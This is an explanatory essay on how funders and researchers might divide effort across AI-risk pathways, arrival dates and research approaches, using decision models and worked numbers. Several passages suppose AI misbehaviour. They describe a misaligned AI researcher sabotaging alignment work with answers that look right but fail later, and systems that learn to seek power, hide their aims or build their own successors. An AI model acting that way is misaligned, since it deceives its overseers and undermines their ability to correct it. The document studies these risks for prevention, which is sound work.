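- Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on early arrival, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI research is automated by 2027.
- Funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well.
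- People who want to improve the long-run future in other ways should tentatively plan for ten years or more, because their work matters only if no takeover happens, and Forethought thinks humanity is likelier to avoid one if AI arrives late.

The advice to funders relies partly on the effective altruism community continuing to grow. Forethought estimates that the community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would also have those eight years to enter the field, so the community's contribution might matter less even as it grew.

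The advice to plan for late arrival is least convincing for research on coups, which Forethought includes in the work on the long-run future. Taylor guesses that the United States has an 85% chance of dominating the world in the 2027 scenario and that, if it does, the chance of a coup there is 22%, which gives a combined risk of about 19%. Her guesses for 2045 are 35% and 7%, which give about 2.5%. If audits in American companies would remove a tenth of the risk in either scenario, and the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 70% in the early one and 90% in the late one, the audits would do about six times as much good with early arrival. By contrast, someone who wants to prevent concentration of power in China would have reason to plan for late arrival.

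### Different deadlines for different pathways

Research on preventing AI takeover needs to produce results by about the time automated AI research begins. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a misaligned one could build its own successors. Even a good alignment method may be useless if it arrives a year after automated research begins. Work on coup prevention needs to be finished before AI can replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a ruler needs. Replacing them may require more than skill at AI research, but rapid progress would shorten the time between the start of automated research and that point.

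The risk of biological misuse recurs every year for as long as attackers have capable AI and society lacks good defences. Forethought calls this "state risk". If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one is 4.4% over nine years and 9.1% over 19. If superintelligence arrives late, researchers have more time to build defences, but people also need those defences for longer. A defence ready in 2030 would still be useful in 2040, so a funder who is unsure about timelines has less reason to worry that the work will come too late.

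Work on conflict has to be done before AI systems or their owners make early commitments that could rule out a peaceful settlement. The risk of gradual disempowerment depends on how far AI has spread through the economy. In Forethought's 2035 scenario, AI at least as good as today's has had nearly a decade to spread before AI research becomes fully automated. In the 2027 scenario, most industries have barely adopted AI, and a takeover or coup could come before people gradually lose much influence. A funder who expects late arrival should therefore attribute a larger share of the risk to gradual disempowerment.

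A funder can use Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model to compare pathways with different deadlines, but needs a separate estimate of each pathway's deadline to calculate how much work that pathway will receive by then.

### What can wait for automated researchers

A future AI system might do in a week what now takes a human team a year. This strengthens Ord's case for delay, since he listed better tools among the reasons research could be easier later. Forethought adds that research would be far easier to buy, because an employer could run as many copies of a capable AI worker as it could afford, without finding and training each one.

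However, there may be no period in which AI can do the research, people can trust its results and the danger hasn't yet arrived. Forethought expects such a period to be longer if powerful AI arrives late, because progress after a late arrival is likely to be slower. Its 2027 scenario leaves little time to use AI labour before superintelligence.

Suppose a funder can pay for 10 researcher-years now or save the money and buy the equivalent of 100 researcher-years from AI later. Without the grant, the field will have 100 researcher-years. If there is a usable period of AI research, other people will use it too and bring the total to 1,000. With logarithmic returns, the grant's value depends roughly on the percentage by which it increases the total.

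| | Usable period | No usable period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researcher-years now | 1% more work | 10% more work |
| 100 researcher-years later | 10% more work | Nothing |

If the chance of a usable period is 30%, research now adds 7.3% on average and waiting adds 3%. If the chance is 70%, research now adds 3.7% and waiting adds 7%. Waiting is better above about 53%. The tenfold advantage in research labour isn't enough to decide between the two, because everyone else would have it too.

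The calculation should be made separately for each task, because some tasks are better suited to waiting than others. Large programming jobs are good candidates for delay, since the automated coder would arrive before the superhuman researcher, and tests can catch many of the mistakes. Research on how to detect sabotage by an AI researcher, and on what evidence would be enough to trust it, can't wait, because people need the answers before they can rely on its work. A misaligned system asked to improve alignment methods would have a reason to give answers that look right and fail later.

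Other tasks take time that faster thinking can't remove. Better programming would not have made the cells grow faster in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. AI might draft a law on outside audits in an hour, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and companies would need staff who knew how to comply. Funders should start these slow steps early, even if they leave much of the technical detail to AI.

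Automation will therefore help some pathways more than others. Takeover research is largely done on computers, so AI could speed it up greatly, but a hostile AI doing the research could also do the most damage in this field. Research on coups and biological defence has more steps that depend on institutions or laboratories. A funder who expects a period when AI can do useful research could spend more of today's budget on those steps and on checking AI's work, and less on technical questions that AI could soon answer.

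### Spending now or saving

Saved money can earn interest and pay for research once people understand the danger better, but it doesn't help if powerful AI arrives before the money is spent. Suppose powerful AI will arrive either in two years, after the whole field has spent $1 billion, or in ten years, after it has spent $5 billion. A donor can spend $1 million now, which would help in either case, or invest it at 7% a year and spend $1.4 million in five years, which would help only with late arrival.

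With logarithmic returns, the value of a dollar in each case is proportional to the probability of that case divided by the field's total spending. Suppose today's research is as relevant to a late arrival as research done in five years. If early arrival has a 30% chance, spending now is then worth 2.2 times as much as saving, and saving is better only if that chance is below about 7%. If today's research is only half as relevant to a late arrival, spending now is still worth 1.9 times as much as saving at a 30% chance of early arrival.

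This model suits a small donor whose grant barely changes the total. When a donor supplies most of the field's money, each extra dollar it spends this year makes the next one less useful, so it should spread its spending over more years. It also has to guess what other donors will do. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money in its fields, though it is unsure how much will come or when. That favours spending now, because money will be less scarce later and organisations have to grow before they can use the new money. Coefficient Giving judges that money its grantees receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

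### Splitting a budget between early and late arrival

If returns are logarithmic in both scenarios, the total effort aimed at each should be proportional to its probability multiplied by the relevance of today's work. Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and late arrival 70%, and today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late. The ratio is then 0.45 to 0.70, so 39% of total effort should go to early arrival.

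That is a share of everyone's effort, including others' future work. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and others will spend $50 million on preparing for early arrival and $400 million on preparing for late arrival. The early scenario should receive $215 million of the $550 million total, but the funder can raise early spending only to $150 million, so it should spend its whole budget there. If others will instead spend $200 million on early arrival, the funder should give about $74 million to the early scenario and $26 million to the late one. A funder can therefore think late arrival is much more likely and still be right to spend mostly on the early scenario, provided others haven't already done so.

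Coefficient Giving's team for short timelines, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, works out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its thematic teams hedge across different arrival dates. This arrangement is sensible for an organisation that has to plan for both early and late arrival. The short-timelines team can reject a good project because it would take six years, and a thematic team can still fund it without having to claim that it will be ready by 2028. The teams could still duplicate grants, or each assume that the other will cover an urgent problem, so someone has to review their grants together.

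Ord thinks that governments and universities prepare too little for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to get the full five years. That loss is smaller than the difference in value between many people's best project and their second best. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value, and a project half as good that finished in a year would probably be better.

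Late arrival also changes which projects are worth pursuing. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies may lead the industry and different people will hold office, so a plan that depends on today's chief executives may be worthless. He also worries that people who warn loudly of powerful AI arriving in 2027 will lose their audience if it doesn't. Cotton-Barratt had the same worry in 2015 and thought careful communication could guard against it. A funder can reduce this risk by stating the probability of early arrival whenever it explains a grant for that scenario.

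Much of the work serves both scenarios. Forethought notes that direct research aimed at early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI comes late. Work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early, because a student recruited in 2026 can't lead a research team in 2027. But some preparations for late arrival must start before early arrival has been ruled out. One of Forethought's examples is building a strong AI safety field in China, which would take many years and would matter most if China led the industry when powerful AI arrived.

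## Concentrating or spreading effort

Splitting a budget between early and late arrival is one way to cope with an unknown future. But many people who want to prevent a catastrophe do better to concentrate their money than to spread it over everything else they are unsure about. The main reason investors buy shares in many companies doesn't apply to saving lives.

### Why investors diversify

Portfolio theory, the standard account of how to combine investments, assumes that investors dislike *variance*, the spread of possible returns around their average. This is reasonable for someone saving for retirement, because a second million dollars would improve their life less than the first, and losing everything would be a disaster. Investors can avoid the worst outcomes without giving up much average return by holding assets that don't all fall together.

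Suppose that one research programme has a 1% chance of saving a million people, and another is certain to save 8,000. The risky programme saves 10,000 in expectation. If returns are constant, splitting the money equally guarantees 4,000 lives but lowers the expected number to 9,000. The guarantee may comfort the funder, but the millionth person saved has as much to gain as the first. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, tried to be neutral about this kind of risk. A company that loses all its money goes bankrupt, but a foundation that does no good suffers no similar penalty.

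There are better reasons to spread effort. Returns diminish, so a funder large enough to use up its best option should move on to the next. A funder may also distrust its own estimates or be unsure which values to act on.

A funder that distrusts its estimates should move the least reliable ones towards the average before deciding whether to spread its money. Suppose ten programmes would each save 100 lives, and the funder's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest estimate will be about 146 on average, so a funder that backs the apparent winner will usually be disappointed. Spreading the money would not save more lives, because the programmes are equally good. If the programmes look similar after the estimates are adjusted, diminishing returns are a reason to fund several.

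### Ten researchers and two approaches

Diminishing returns can favour spreading effort even when one approach is clearly more promising. Suppose that ten researchers want a way to detect hidden aims in AI systems. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B, independently, has a 40% chance. If an approach is workable, *n* researchers working on it have a 1 − 0.7ⁿ chance of success, which is 30% for one researcher and 97% for ten. Only one approach needs to succeed.

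| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 62.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 66.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 67.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 66.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 38.9% |

If nine people already work on A, a tenth would add 0.7 percentage points there but 5.1 on B. The exact split of the ten hardly matters, since anything from seven on A and three on B to five on each is within a percentage point of the best split. If there are only three researchers, they should all work on A, where there is still plenty for each of them to do, but splitting becomes worthwhile once there is a fourth.

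The benefit also depends on whether the approaches would fail for the same reasons.

| Relation between the approaches | All ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of them can be workable | 58% | 83% |
| Independent | 58% | 67% |
| B is workable only if A is | 58% | 57% |

In the last case, B offers no protection against the failure of A, so the funder should put everyone on A. Two methods of reading a neural network's internal workings might have this relationship, because both would fail if the network stored its aims in a form nobody could interpret. A funder who wants protection should look for an approach that could work in that case too, such as limiting the damage a hostile system can do.

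### How scientists divide themselves

If each of the ten researchers chooses the approach more likely to work, nobody will pursue B. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) includes a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that the photographs are more promising, so they all use them. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they have not found it.

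In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and the field later accepted that continents move. Kitcher thinks the community was better off for having this minority, even if its members were unreasonable to hold out.

Kitcher also calculates the best division. He assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods can't both succeed and that *n* workers succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Out of *N* workers, the number who should use method A is

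*N* / 2 + ln(*p*(A) / *p*(B)) / 2*k*.

For the ten researchers, *k* is 0.36 and the formula gives 5.6, close to the six in the table. The formula starts from an equal split and shifts people towards the better method. The shift is smaller if the methods are almost equally good or if extra workers help quickly.

Ambition can lead people to nearly the same division without a planner. Suppose each approach that succeeds earns a prize, and everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of winning. If all ten people work on A, each has a 5.8% chance. The first person to move to B would have a 12% chance, so people keep moving until seven work on A and three on B. The group's chance of success is then 66.9%, almost as high as with the best split.

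Self-interest works less well if an approach needs a *critical mass* of people before it makes much progress. Kitcher models this with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose 20 researchers all work on A, and each approach needs eight people to reach its full potential. On his curve, someone who moved to B alone would cut their chance of a prize from 3% to 1.7%, so nobody moves. If eight moved together, everyone on both approaches would have a 5% chance, and the group's chance of success would rise from 60% to 76%. Kitcher concludes that giving laboratory directors the power to move whole teams can help. A funder can do the same by paying for a full team at the start.

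Michael Strevens explained the *priority rule*, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, as a way to distribute scientists among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing adds little, so society has little reason to reward it. This argument fits AI safety imperfectly. If one team claims to have a test for hidden aims, a second team that independently checks the test may do as much good as the inventors, but the priority rule gives it little credit. The rule also gives little credit to someone who shows that an approach can't work. Funders therefore have reason to pay for both kinds of work directly.

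*Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010) credits Kitcher and Strevens with pioneering this kind of model. One objection to Kitcher's version is that real scientists don't know each method's chance of success. He replies that they often have a rough sense of which methods are overcrowded, and that his numbers idealise this sense. That reply is fairly convincing for established fields but much less so for AI safety, where experts disagree about whether whole approaches can work. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both models and proposed another, which *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes. They treat research approaches as points on a landscape, where each point's height represents the approach's scientific value. Scientists don't know the landscape's shape at first and learn it by exploring.

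Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between methods of unknown quality and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. He found that if everyone sees every result immediately, a few unlucky results can make the whole community drop the better method.

Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and an old one works 50% of the time. Two teams each try the new method ten times, and each team drops it if it works in fewer than half of the trials the team knows about. If they pool all 20 results, there is a 13% chance that both will drop it. If they keep their results separate, that chance is only 3%. But if the new method works only 40% of the time, the chance that at least one team keeps using it is 24% with pooling and 60% without. Keeping results separate therefore makes it more likely that at least one team will continue with a new method, whether it is better or worse than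 the old one. This makes most sense when mistakenly rejecting a method would be hard to reverse.

Teams can also share their results and still pursue a rival approach if some members are slow to change their minds or a funder commits to the approach for several years. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models by Kitcher, Strevens, Zollman and others, finds that many of the benefits of dividing work come from differences among the researchers. For AI safety, sharing results while reserving some funding for unpopular approaches is better than secrecy, because others need to hear about a dangerous failure quickly.

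### Worldview diversification

Researchers who disagree about an approach can still agree on what would count as success, but funders often can't. Karnofsky defines a *worldview* as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving over others. *Worldview diversification* means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

He begins with the case against splitting money between causes. Open Philanthropy's 2016 figures implied that a good health charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of life for a hen for about a cent. The campaigns do 100 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters a hundredth as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter at all. The two options are unlikely to be about equally good, so splitting the money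 almost certainly gives a large part of it to the worse one.

His main reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that, for causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money might achieve only twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, and the first unit does 5 units of good under the funder's favourite and 1 under each of the others. Putting everything into the favourite achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while putting one unit into each achieves 5 + 9 = 14. If the same pattern of returns holds at every scale, the best split gives the favourite 53% of the money and achieves 15.7. If the favourite were 100 times as good as the others, it should receive about 99%.

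Karnofsky thinks mistakes in the estimates strengthen the argument for spreading the money. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money then achieves about 1,011 on average, compared with 208 for concentrating it. But if returns didn't diminish, concentrating would achieve 1,040, slightly more than spreading. So even an enormous mistake is a reason to diversify only if returns diminish.

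In another argument, ten people with different values must agree on a rule before they know which of them will control the money. If that person spends it all on their own cause, each of the ten has a 10% chance of getting 2 units of what they value, or 0.2 on average. If that person divides it equally, each is certain to get 1 unit. All ten would agree to divide it. The person in control would then get 1 unit instead of 2, and the other nine would each get 1 unit instead of none.

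The weakness of this argument is that nobody has made such an agreement, and the result depends on who is imagined to take part. It also gives little guidance on most choices among AI pathways, because people who want to prevent takeovers and people who want to prevent pandemics usually agree that mass death is bad. It matters more for a choice between preventing extinction and preventing extreme suffering, where the Center on Long-Term Risk and its critics disagree about ethics.

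A further objection is that Karnofsky avoids the calculation that would most weaken his conclusion. If one worldview implies that its causes are 10,000 times as valuable, even a 1% chance that it is right seems enough to justify giving it nearly everything. He answers that he doesn't trust such calculations and regards the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in value, though he admits that this is hard to model formally. His caution is reasonable when a huge multiplier rests on a speculative argument, but it doesn't settle how much a funder should give each worldview. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing money into "buckets" according to how plausible each worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what fairness agreements its supporters might make. Applying these criteria still takes a lot of judgement.

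After the foundation changed its name in November 2025, Jeremy Klemin wrote in its newsletter that worldview diversification was one of the concepts essential to its grantmaking.

### Robust decision-making

A funder can also look for a plan that does reasonably well whichever forecast turns out to be right. Analysts at RAND developed *robust decision-making* for this purpose. They test a plan against many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and change it to do better there. They can compare plans by *regret*, the difference between what a plan achieves in some future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved.

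In this invented example, the figures are percentage points of catastrophic risk removed.

| Plan | If takeover is the main danger | If coups are the main danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on takeover | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All on coups | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Half on each | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Splitting the budget has the smallest possible regret. It also has the highest expected value if the chance that takeover is the main danger is between 30% and 62.5%, so two colleagues who put that chance at 35% and 60% can agree on a plan without settling their argument. But if the chance is 90%, spending everything on takeover removes 4.5 points on average and splitting removes only 3.4, so the funder would give up about a quarter of the expected benefit to avoid regret.

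The result can also depend on which futures are included. Suppose we add a very unlikely future in which a third programme would remove 10 points of risk and the other two would do nothing. Every plan in the table now has a largest regret of 10, while spending everything on the third programme has a largest regret of 5. A funder who looked only at regret would have to spend everything on the third programme, even if the chance of that future were one in a million. It is safer to keep rough probabilities in the calculation and use robustness to find plans that still do well if those probabilities are somewhat wrong.

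### Anthropic's portfolio across easy and hard futures

AI companies face a similar problem because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a "portfolio approach" to three kinds of scenario:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to society.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
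- **Pessimistic:** nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so people must not build it.

Anthropic planned to develop safer training techniques and better ways to tell whether a system is safe. In a pessimistic scenario, the techniques would fail, and the company would use that failure as evidence to persuade others to stop. It warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

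The statement didn't assign probabilities or budget shares to the scenarios, so it was a portfolio only in a loose sense. Anthropic aimed mainly at intermediate scenarios, where it expected safety research to make the most difference. That is sensible, but a company that sells AI has a financial interest in believing that the pessimistic scenario is wrong. Outsiders would need to know in advance what evidence would lead the company to issue a warning.

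By October 2026, Anthropic's public plans had taken a different form, with dated goals for areas of work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic aims to automate its investigations of some cyberattacks by January 2027 and make broad improvements in security by July 2027. It also plans to publish a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators by 15 December 2026. On 19 October it retired its alignment goal in its existing form while it considers which goals would be most effective. The roadmap lists only some of Anthropic's priorities, so this doesn't mean that it has stopped alignment research. Its separate Risk Reports, published under its scaling policy, evaluate several kinds of catastrophic risk.

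Outsiders can check a dated goal more easily than a promise to cover many scenarios. But the roadmap makes it harder to see how much effort addresses the possibility that alignment is very difficult.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, argues for taking that possibility seriously. Its author thinks current models are fairly well aligned and expects researchers to cope with problems that are easy to detect. The author worries more about systems trained to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which might learn to seek power and hide their aims. At the beginning of 2024, the author put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. The essay recommends nine lines of research, including interpretability, better oversight of systems smarter than people, and control measures as a backup in case the others aren't ready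 in time. This is one researcher's opinion, but it suggests that if companies will fix the easy problems anyway to make their products work, safety funders should put most of their effort into the hard ones.

### Small donors and single researchers

A company or large foundation can spread its effort across several possibilities, but a small donor usually shouldn't. Someone who gives $10,000 to a field that spends $100 million raises its total by 0.01%, so the last dollar does about as much good as the first. Because returns barely diminish, the donor should give everything to the best option. Karnofsky doesn't recommend worldview diversification even to someone who gives $100,000 a year.

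Donors may still want to be sure of achieving something. In the comments on *Most donors get risk wrong*, a reader asked why donors shouldn't simply support a few of the options with the highest expected value, regardless of risk. The author thought that advice very defensible but didn't want to give it to someone whose tolerance for risk was unknown. That answer is reasonable for a nervous donor who might otherwise stop giving.

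If thousands of small donors follow the same advice, however, their combined gifts can use up the best option's room for more funding. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that small donors are most useful when their views are "decorrelated", meaning that they don't all make the same mistakes. Each can back a different approach with conviction, and the field ends up diversified. This works only if the donors have real reasons for their choices, because picking an unpopular approach just to be different is no better than picking at random.

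For a researcher, specialising matters even more, because splitting a career between virology and bargaining theory may mean never becoming an expert in either. Personal fit can also outweigh the needs of the field. Suppose six people work on approach A and three on approach B from the earlier example, which gives a 65.3% chance of success. An average newcomer would raise this to 66.9% by joining A or 67.2% by joining B, so B is slightly better. A newcomer who could do the work of three people on A would raise it to 68.7% by joining A, so A is the better choice for them.

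Spreading effort is also limited by the smallest team that can do useful work. On Kitcher's critical-mass curve, if each approach needed ten people to reach its full potential, one person would achieve 2.8% of it and five would achieve half. Putting five people on each approach would give a 44% chance of success, compared with 60% for putting all ten on A. Grantmaking has thresholds too: Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one full-time staff member for each cause, with one to three colleagues who know enough to give informed feedback, and expected less benefit from adding more people.

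Funders can often meet the threshold by coordinating. Suppose that two foundations can each pay for five researchers, and a team needs at least four. If each foundation supports three people on A and two on B at its own institute, none of the four teams is large enough. If one foundation funds A and the other funds B, both approaches get a large enough team. The foundations don't need to agree on which approach is better, as long as each knows what the other will fund and neither undermines the other's work.

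### One dominant funder or two

Coordination is easiest with a single large funder, but the whole field then depends on that funder's judgement. A philanthropy adviser argued in 2026 that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He disclosed that his advisory service and fund could benefit from more donors spreading their money.

In AI safety, he wrote, Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. If one of its programme officers turns down an organisation, nobody else may be able to replace the grant. He had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, which suggests that its opinions influence projects before anyone applies. A scandal or loss of money at a dominant funder could also damage the whole field. When the FTX Foundation collapsed in 2022 with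 the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, the collapse did a lot of harm even though the foundation had supplied a fairly small share of the money.

He also doubted that one organisation could grow fast enough to handle the large volume of donations expected from people who made fortunes in AI. Coefficient Giving has already grown rapidly. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%, and describes its growing role in managing money for several donors. More donors would make it less dependent on one fortune, but its staff would still decide where the money goes.

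There are serious arguments against adding a new foundation. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from Coefficient Giving and end up with the same opinions. Inexperienced staff would probably make worse grants at first. Two funders also have to pay for two sets of administration and might accidentally fund the same project.

Having several independent funders can also make harmful grants more likely, because a harmful project gets funded if any one of them misjudges it. This problem is known as the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that 90 good and 10 harmful projects apply for money, and there is enough to fund every approved project. Each funder independently approves 60% of the good projects and 10% of the harmful ones.

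| Funders | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 90 | 7.9 |

The second funder supports another 21.6 good projects and 0.9 harmful ones, which is an improvement unless a harmful project does at least 24 times as much harm as a good one does good. Going from two funders to 15 adds 14.4 good projects and 6 harmful ones, which would be a net loss if that ratio were only about 2.4. The adviser's answer to the curse is similar. He wants a handful of large professional funders who share information, and expects fewer than 15.

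The case for a second large funder is strong if it would bring independent judgement, which depends on where its staff and money come from. Two foundations whose wealth comes from shares in the same AI company could lose it at the same time, and both might hesitate to pay for research that threatens the company. A donor who wants to protect the field against these risks should therefore prefer a funder with different assets and advisers. The funders should tell one another about possible harms before approving a project, but decide independently which promising ideas to support.

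## Moving effort as evidence arrives

Funders can usually change how they divide their effort later. They can pay for a study before they commit, try an approach for a year, or keep some money back until a danger becomes clearer. Each option delays work that could start today, so funders need to know when learning more is worth the delay.

### What a better estimate is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to be if the decision-maker learns something first. For information that removes all doubt about a question, it is

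(average benefit of the best choice for each possible answer) − (benefit of the best choice without the answer).

In the three-pathway example, a funder with 100 researcher-years should give them all to coup research, a small field working on a 5% risk. Suppose the 5% is an average of two equally likely possibilities. The chance of a coup is 9.9% if today's institutions are fragile and 0.1% if they are sturdy. The funder could learn from a study which is true. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the 100 researcher-years would remove.

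| | If the chance is 9.9% | If the chance is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the study, all on coups | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| With the study, best choice in each case | 1.57 (coups) | 0.14 (takeover) | 0.85 |

The study raises the expected benefit by about 8%. All of the gain comes from the case in which institutions are sturdy and the funder switches to takeover research. A funder who knew the study's answer could achieve as much with 89 researcher-years as with 100 without it, so it is worth spending up to about 11 researcher-years on the study.

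The same answer is worth more to a funder with a larger budget. A funder with 1,000 researcher-years should be willing to give up nearly 290 of them to get it. Funders who face the same question therefore have good reason to jointly fund a study that none would fund alone.

Information that can't change a choice is worth nothing to the person choosing. Suppose the 5% chance of a coup is an average of two equally likely values, 8% and 2%, and a study could show which is right. Coup research is the best use of all 100 researcher-years as long as the chance of a coup is above 1.5%, so the funder would do the same thing whatever the study found. A better estimate of takeover risk would be equally useless for this grant unless it might exceed 33%. Either study might still be worth paying for if it would persuade a government to act.

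Real studies can also be wrong. If the study of institutions were right 80% of the time, a finding that they were sturdy would lower the funder's estimate only to about 2%, which is still above 1.5%, so the study would be worthless. Even if it were right 90% of the time, it would be worth less than one researcher-year. Before paying for a study, a funder should write down what result would change the grant and how likely the study is to produce it.

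Some questions pass this test easily. Cotton-Barratt collected his colleagues' guesses about early and late arrival of AI and noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He thought the estimates might be easy to improve, because hardly anyone had worked on them.

### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, calculated the value of research on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), using an example that compares two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion but would help only against the ones astronomers can easily see. A year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion and would also help after a comet strike or a nuclear war.

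If the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, tracking reduces the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as the food. If it also covers nuclear war, the food reduces the risk about two and a half times as much per dollar as tracking. Perfect information about the risks and the measures would be worth about $400 million in the narrower analysis and $2 billion in the wider one. Barrett offers these figures only as an illustration, but the reversal is a good reason to compare pathways together before studying any of them in depth. He suggests starting with a broad, shallow model of all the risks, then adding detail where information would be most valuable.

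The $400 million is odd, because the narrower analysis gives a 99.9% chance that tracking is the better measure, so information could hardly change that choice. Barrett's formula gives a different answer from the standard definition because it calculates how much a funder could pay for research and still reduce risk as cheaply as it had expected to. If a $10 billion measure turns out to remove 20% more risk than expected, his formula values that discovery at $2 billion, although the measure would have worked just as well without it.

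Barrett assumes that budgets are not a constraint, so good news about a measure might change a government's decision by leading it to buy more of that measure. A funder dividing a fixed budget should use the standard definition.

### Trying new approaches and returning to old ones

Researchers also learn by doing the work. *Exploitation* means putting effort into the approaches they already have, and *exploration* means looking for new ones. Too little exploration can leave a field stuck with a poor method, while too much means nobody works on a good method long enough to succeed.

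This choice is difficult because failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who can start a new approach at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A valid approach eventually succeeds, but more slowly if the problem is hard, and a flawed one never does.

If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is simple. They work on each approach for a fixed time, then drop it and never return. If they don't know, they should sometimes go back. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If a unit of time is a year, the solver should work as follows for as long as nothing succeeds:

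| Period | Work |
|---|---|
| First 1.06 years | First approach |
| Next 1.06 years | Second approach |
| Next seven weeks | Both approaches |
| After that | Third approach |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. During the first period, the chance that the first approach is valid falls from 75% to 41%. It then rises to 43% while the second approach is failing, because a second failure suggests that the problem is hard and that the first approach needed more time. The chance of a hard problem rises from 50% to 69% over the two periods. A new approach would also be slow on a hard problem and would take resources to start, so it is better to return briefly to the old ones.

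Wu also finds that the solver should spend longer on each approach as failures accumulate. The solver should never stop trying new approaches if a hard problem is still soluble, but should start only a limited number if "hard" means impossible.

The model leaves out some important features of AI risk. Its solver prefers early success but has no deadline, and it knows the odds that an approach is valid. The approaches succeed or fail independently, although Wu says that some correlation would not change the main results. The seven weeks therefore can't be used to set a real research schedule. But the reasoning applies to a funder who closed one programme on detecting hidden aims and then saw two others fail. Those failures are some evidence that the first programme was closer to succeeding than it looked, so the funder should keep the first programme's data and a record of why it ended.

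Funding can also distort the search. Wu considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the profits but can't see which approaches the entrepreneur is trying. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of starting a new approach but gets only part of the profits, and so stays with each approach too long. A larger share for early success encourages the entrepreneur to try more approaches at the start. But as failures make both sides more pessimistic, the investor may have to offer a larger share later, so the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure.

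Many safety researchers face a similar problem, though they don't usually work for a share of profits. If a grant pays only for the method in the original proposal, a team that changes its mind has to find the money to start again. Funders can reduce the pressure to keep the original method by paying the cost of switching and by judging the first renewal on what the team has learned.

### Acting now or waiting for a warning

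Shah and colleagues set out two options for each risk in Google DeepMind's plan. Researchers can work on defences now, or they can wait for more evidence about the abilities that would make the risk possible. Waiting suits risks that would require abilities beyond any currently foreseeable improvement. The evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and if it doesn't, a defence is much easier to design for a system that people understand.

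Moving effort as evidence arrives is safe only if warning comes early enough. Shah and colleagues rely on *approximate continuity*, the assumption that AI's general abilities don't jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. They can accept some surprises, provided these are not too large, frequent or general. A system that suddenly excels at one task may still be too weak at others to carry out a complicated attack.

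Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast in calendar time. If AI automates AI research, the effort going into new systems could grow so fast that years of progress take months. Shah and colleagues therefore expect to need AI to speed up safety research too. They say a developer could respond to an occasional surprise with a crash programme, but consider this too expensive as a general strategy.

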